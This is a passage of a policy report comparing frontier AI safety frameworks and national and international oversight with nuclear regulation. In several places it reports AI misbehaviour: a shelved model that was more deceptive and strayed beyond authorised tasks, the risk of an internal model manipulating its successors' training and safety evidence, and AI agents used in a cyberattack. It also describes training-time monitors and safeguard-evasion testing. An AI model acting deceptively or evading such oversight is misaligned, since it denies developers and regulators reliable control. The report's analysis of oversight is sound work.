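A few companies published safety frameworks before there was an international commitment to do so. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

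The companies kept their promise to publish safety frameworks better than they kept their promise to stop. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress shortly before the Paris summit, and Google DeepMind (2025) released a new version of its framework the same week. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks in 2025, so at least four of the original 16 signatories were missing.

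The promise to stop was weak from the start, because each company chose its own limits and nobody was responsible for enforcing them. Anthropic has since dropped its unconditional promise. But some places now legally require companies to publish a framework. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### From threshold to sign-off

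The steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A new model that was good at biology would go through them like this:

1. OpenAI defines the dangerous ability in advance. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.
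2. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They start with automated tests and may then bring in human experts.
3. If the model reaches a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm and match each with safeguards, such as refusing certain requests, monitoring for misuse or vetting users.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
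5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FRONTIER Act sets far lower thresholds, so a disaster could count as catastrophic under the bill but be too small for the framework to cover. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms.

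Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on fixed tests. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report explaining what its models can do, how it limits the dangers, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors.

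Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because they went out of date and could miss new dangers. This is a fair reason, but it is harder to catch a company breaking a rule that requires a strong argument than one that requires specific tests. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" as its thresholds. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly.

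| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | A "highly capable" model without a strong safety case, but only under certain competitive conditions | High: no release without adequate safeguards. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No broad release without an approved safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the trust | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
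| Internal deployment | Covered if a model poses significantly more risk than those already reported on | Covered for major new agents, and for any model at Critical | Large-scale use covered at the levels for AI research |

### When rivals are less careful

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make a strong case for safety, in which case it must match them.

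Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. It argues that if a careful company stopped alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research and careless companies would set the pace. This argument could well be right, but any company can make it, including one that overestimates how careful it is. As a partial check, the board and the trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

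OpenAI has a narrower exception, which lets it relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. ConductAtlas notes that Google DeepMind, too, expects the full benefit of its security measures only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

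These clauses are good evidence that a national regulator is needed, because in them companies explain what they cannot promise alone. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

### Astra and the halt rule

OpenAI's strictest rule had its first real test in August 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It confirmed them on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

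Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" at this level until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI slowed development considerably but did not stop all of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. Many other jobs involving Astra also stopped, but some continued under new security requirements.

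It is hard to say whether this broke the rule. OpenAI only had to specify safeguards, which a company can do quickly. It had also expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described the revision as future work. A reactor owner, in contrast, must meet criteria already in its licence. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

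OpenAI's automated monitors now watch its models' activity during training and tests that involve tools. After the most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, so 100,000 chips running models would need roughly 20,000 more to monitor them.

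*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI was training its models offline and, by its own figure, could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This ability to halt output is the closest thing at an AI company to a control-room operator's power to shut down a reactor.

OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, as it explains in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. That would require the check earlier than most of the American bills would. The company admits it cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as those for nuclear power or aviation.

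### Looser and tighter rules

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its safety framework, so the framework no longer covers mass manipulation (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). OpenAI said that the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies would address it. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). OpenAI's revision also tightened some rules by making AI self-improvement a separate category and dealing more seriously with misaligned models inside the company.

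In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its next security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the model's new abilities did not justify the extra protection. The argument may be right, but the timing is awkward, and outsiders have little other evidence for judging the decision.

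Anthropic both strengthened and weakened its controls on itself in 2026. In April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead.

The July version also clarified what counts as doubling the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computation and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it by the same amount, Anthropic will not consider the threshold crossed. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering the strictest part of its policy.

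The latest version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from April 2026, raised a security standard and added a section on governance. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as an improvement overall but calls the governance section "thin", because the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

Outsiders now have more information about the three companies, but Anthropic has made its promise to stop much more conditional. Unlike a nuclear plant owner, all three can change their own limits without a regulator's permission.

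### What the delays cost

Companies have sometimes given up planned releases over safety concerns. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay for customers was short.

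At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could first protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

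Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, though investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement.

The delay may hurt Anthropic much more than it benefits the public. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and its competitors are still training. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), called Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but argued that very low risk would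 require many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

The two delays show that a company can stop itself without a regulator. But Anthropic's leaders delayed voluntarily, and they will also judge whether January's progress is good enough.

### Models that stay inside the company

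On 24 November, six days before Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to control in the companies' own tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report was not a survey, so it can't show how common these views are, but the people who hold them have seen evidence that is not public.

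Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would stop customers from misusing the models but would not stop thieves from stealing the weights. It could also increase the danger from the models themselves, because a developer's most capable models often help to build the next ones. Anthropic warns in its policy that such a model could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. The company told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

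Secrecy is another problem, since outside researchers cannot find faults in a model they have never used. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new model to improve future ones. If both periods began on the same day, Anthropic could use the model to improve its successors for up to 16 days before the public learned of the risk.

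### Scores and embedded evaluators

Outside graders have mostly had to rely on what companies publish. In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was about 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, though a low score could mean either that a company had poor security or that it hadn't disclosed its security measures.

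The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight companies' safety practices in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. These grades reflect the institute's priorities as well as the companies' conduct, and they predate the 2026 frameworks.

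Even simple facts about a company can be hard to establish. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Embedded evaluators could settle more of these questions. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar pilot with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These evaluators resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, except that the company invited them and they cannot call on a regulator to enforce their findings. Their work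 also depends on staff speaking candidly, which may have become harder since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that involved contacts with METR.

### Is there an INPO for AI?

The closest industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum funds safety research and publishes guidance, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information could prevent a missed warning like the one before Three Mile Island.

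INPO, the nuclear operators' association, inspects and rates its members, but the Forum does not. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. The policy requires a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

METR may be better placed than the Forum to fill this gap, because it now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could compare the two companies on the same questions, and unlike INPO it publishes its findings. However, METR is not a peer of these companies, so it cannot apply the pressure that INPO's members put on one another. An AI equivalent of INPO would need every frontier developer to join, accept a common standard and let the others see its results.

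The limits on AI's abilities that OpenAI proposed to other labs in November could form part of such a standard. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how a company would pass. Even a common standard would probably need a regulator's backing, as INPO's did at Peach Bottom.

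## What national and state governments do now

Developers in the United States can train and release a frontier model without a licence. Under the American rules in force in December 2026, some developers must publish documents and report accidents, and they can volunteer to have government staff test their models. The European Union and China have stronger powers over what companies offer the public. Most of these rules are less than two years old, so they show what officials are allowed to do more clearly than how well it works.

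### Voluntary testing for the US government

The main federal arrangement comes from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. The NSA helps develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and its director decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

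A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Those partners may get the model well before the public does, which gives defenders some time to fix their systems.

Each step is optional. A developer could learn that its model was over the threshold and release it the next day. The order states that its testing provisions do not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

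The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency, the NSA, rather than a civilian regulator. The NSA has the expertise, but it uses software flaws for espionage, so it has an interest in the abilities it assesses.

The government finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret. The NSA's deputy director also declined to name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a cyber test would help companies train for it and show attackers what to look for. But a list of participants would carry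 neither risk, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has stayed away.

A software security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". That is probably right about making companies hand over models, but President Joe Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report large training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on this use of the law. The government also has other powers over particular models, such as those it used in June to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models.

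### A testing centre with $10 million

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, has most of the government's civilian testing experience. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre first announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, the news site MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none,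 which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

Voluntary testing has led to security fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. The company fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that outside testers find things developers miss. But OpenAI wanted those flaws fixed anyway, so we can't infer much about what a company would do if a fix meant months of delay.

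The centre received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP puts the centre's available funding at about $15 million because it also counts part of a loan from a government technology fund. In IFP's model, a senior government specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 specialists and leave only about $200,000 for computing.

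IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, about what IFP considers enough for a minimal version that runs basic tests. More money would also help the centre hire, since people able to test frontier models can easily earn more at the companies that build them.

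The centre's independence has weakened too. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some critics worry that the White House might alter or soften findings to suit the industry, according to ABC News. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders could more easily notice political interference if the centre published its results.

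### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each board review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text acknowledges that Congress might later turn the steps into law.

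Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members run the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's technology work, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

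By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord. But the FTC, a member of the task force, can already act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an audit it never had might be breaking existing law.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and was the first American law written specifically for frontier developers. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to, and puts the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must:

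- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't provide for inspections or give anyone the power to block a model. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

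SB 53 makes the promises in a company's framework legally binding. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also leave its more ambitious promises out of the framework. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework for California and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

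The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with strong cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute illustrates why enforcement is difficult when the regulated company writes the rule.

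No fine under SB 53 appears to be public. California did sue OpenAI in November over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, the Los Angeles Times reported, but the case is at an early stage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

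Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This would let an outsider compare a company's documents with its conduct. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as those in the Gujarat pollution study.

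### Preemption, or who gets to decide for the whole country

States make these rules separately, but a frontier model reaches every state. If one state delays a release, customers elsewhere probably wait too. If California regulates its AI companies lightly because they bring jobs and taxes, people in Ohio share the danger without having a vote. The fight over preemption is about who should settle such conflicts.

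The White House wants to override state AI laws, but an executive order cannot do that by itself, so the administration needs either Congress or the courts. In March 2026 it sent Congress a proposal to override the laws, which had not passed when SecureWorld wrote about it. Narrower bills were also pending. Congress has been reluctant, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill. In the courts, the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

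Supporters of a single national rule argue on practical grounds that fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and audits would occupy safety staff who could be testing models. States also lack the classified intelligence needed to judge some threats, and they cannot negotiate with China. If several states could each block a release, the strictest would effectively decide for the country, even if most Americans disagreed. California accepts a version of this argument within its borders, since SB 53 overrides any new city or county rules on the same risks.

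Supporters of state laws answer that there is no federal rule to replace them. SB 53 is currently the main binding American law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and overriding it would leave the September accord in its place. States have also moved faster than Congress and learned from one another. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois added audits.

Complying with several states' laws takes less work than one might expect from the number of laws. California and New York use similar definitions, and a company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in both. So far, the duties differ in strictness more than they contradict each other. That could change if states began to set their own technical tests or to license models.

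Nuclear law offers a useful precedent for dividing power between federal and state governments. The federal government controls the radiological safety of reactors, and states cannot set stricter safety standards. In a 1983 case involving Pacific Gas & Electric, the Supreme Court confirmed this but let California block new nuclear plants for economic reasons. A year later, the Court let a jury award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, even though federal law governed the plant's safety. States also regulate many smaller users of radioactive material under agreements with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In giving up control over reactor safety, states deferred to a federal regulator that licenses and inspects every plant. The federal government currently does much less to oversee AI.

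States can also avoid requiring duplicate reports while keeping their own laws. SB 53 lets California accept a report made under a federal rule if that rule is at least as strict. Congress could encourage every state to do the same and give only a federal agency the power to block models. That seems the best division for now, because conflicting decisions to block a model would do much more damage than an extra report.

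### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document how they built these models and summarise the training data. Stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is the Act's threshold for "systemic risk" and a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Their developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test for serious dangers and reduce them, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

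A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each large model by the time they release it. They must usually also involve independent outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

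Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model through an interface or its source code, and appoint outside experts to do so. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

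The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a recall under these powers in the first four months. That is too soon to judge how willing it is to use them, especially since developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The bans that Europeans have seen in practice came from privacy law. Italy's data-protection authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks in 2023 and ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, although people could still download DeepSeek's published weights. These decisions suggest that a determined national authority can act against a foreign developer within days, though neither concerned catastrophic risk.

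The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on the safety of large models. It both regulates AI and promotes European AI. The US Congress separated those two roles for nuclear power when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

### British testers without a veto

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of roughly $80 million, about eight times that of its American counterpart. It tests frontier models before release, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and publishes much of its research. No law requires developers to cooperate, and the institute cannot fine a company or delay a release.

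Developers cooperate partly because they get expert testing for free, with help from government specialists on weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute would make an excellent technical department for a regulator. Without a regulator behind it, its influence depends on companies continuing to give it access voluntarily, which could make it cautious about criticizing them in public.

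### Chinese filing rules

Since August 2023, China has required some AI services to go through an official review that in practice resembles licensing. Before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the service themselves before accepting the filing. They had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

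A national standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 more that the model should refuse. When tested on questions it should refuse, the model must refuse at least 95%. Many of the questions concern political content, so a model could pass by avoiding forbidden subjects and still be good at finding ways to hack a power grid.

Chinese officials have used their power to stop services far more than Western officials have. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the regulator reported action against more than 3,500 apps and other AI products. Most were tools for tasks such as faking faces and voices, so the campaign doesn't show that the regulator could handle a dangerous frontier model. The filing rules don't apply to models that a company uses only for its own research.

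China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). These standards could apply to training and internal deployment, which most Western rules cover only lightly.

### Deadlines for reporting an accident

| Regime | Deadline for the first report |
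|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| China's general cybersecurity rules | 4 hours for relatively serious incidents; 1 hour at critical infrastructure |
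| NRC | 1 hour after a plant declares an emergency |

The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Suppose a developer finds that someone has copied a frontier model's weights, but nobody has been hurt. A company that signed the EU code must report this within five days. California counts a theft of weights as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, so the company might not have to report it to the state, even though a report at that point could be the last chance to prevent harm.

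The best argument for California's 15-day reporting deadline is that early reports are often wrong or incomplete. The EU code addresses this with a short first report, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. New York could accept a similar short first report.

None of these deadlines ensures that a warning reaches other developers. California will publish anonymous summaries of incidents once a year from 2027, so a company could wait many months to learn about a fault that its own model also has. During that wait, developers could miss a warning of an accident, as the nuclear industry did before Three Mile Island.

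### Measured against the NRC

| | Licence | Resident inspection | Power to stop | Funding and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Required to build and run a reactor | At least two inspectors at each plant | Can order a shutdown or withdraw a licence | More than $900 million a year, mostly from industry fees |
| US testing programmes | None | None; tests by agreement | None | $10 million a year for CAISSI; the NSA's share is secret |
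| State laws | None; New York has registration | None; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | None in the frontier laws of California and New York | Mostly existing state offices |
| European Union | None; developers must notify the Commission | None; the AI Office can demand access | Can restrict or recall a model | More than 125 staff in the AI Office in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | None | None; tests by agreement | None | About $80 million a year |
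| China | Filing before a public launch | None; officials test before launch | Can suspend a service | No separate public figure |

China's licensing system is the closest to the NRC's, and the EU has the clearest legal power to withdraw a frontier model. Both mostly act when a model is released to the public, after any internal deployment, whereas a reactor needs the NRC's permission before it starts.

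No government requires resident inspectors at AI laboratories. The METR staff now working at Anthropic and OpenAI are there at the companies' invitation. Adding inspectors would not require a scientific breakthrough, or many people, since there are only a handful of companies to inspect.

Funding is the easiest gap to close. The United States has about 95 operating power reactors, and the NRC spends nearly $10 million for each one, though some of that money goes to other work. CAISSI has about the same amount for the entire AI industry. If eight frontier developers each needed as much oversight as one reactor, the cost would be about $76 million, close to both IFP's estimate and the British budget. The match is partly luck, since nobody knows how much work it takes to inspect an AI developer properly. Developers could afford to pay for oversight through fees, as nuclear companies do. A $10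 million annual fee would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

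## What international bodies do now

No international body set up to deal with AI can inspect a company or compel a state. Several compare testing methods, assess evidence or bring governments together, but all depend on voluntary cooperation. The European Union can inspect developers and recall models, but only for its own market. The UN Security Council could in principle impose binding measures on every country, but the United States and China can each veto them.

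### The network of AI institutes

The body with the most technical expertise is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes how members changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom is coordinating the network in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

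Members use their own staff for the work, and no separate budget for the network is public. They have published three joint testing exercises so far, which are the closest thing to an experiment in shared inspection.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. They used old, fairly easy tests because they wanted to compare methods more than to learn about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores:

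| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (% correct) | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes compared their code and traced the gap in their mathematics results to how their software picked out the model's answer and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's first result implied that the model got about 10% of the problems wrong, nearly three times the corrected figure.

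On the reading test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompts, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. The model scored more than nine points higher in the American team's test than in the British team's.

If a treaty had applied extra rules to models that scored above 80 on this test, Llama would have been covered according to one institute and exempt according to the other two. On a test of dangerous abilities, the lower score would make the model look less capable than it was. Weighing plutonium also involves measurement error, but the amount of plutonium doesn't depend on how an inspector phrases a question. Inspectors could agree on prompts and code in advance, but a fixed procedure would soon go out of date and give developers something to train for.

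### The same safeguards in ten languages

In February 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in ten languages of Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two more models with published weights. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about topics such as crime, privacy and plagiarism. Some were designed to get around the models' safeguards.

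Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. They were weakest at resisting trickery, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time.

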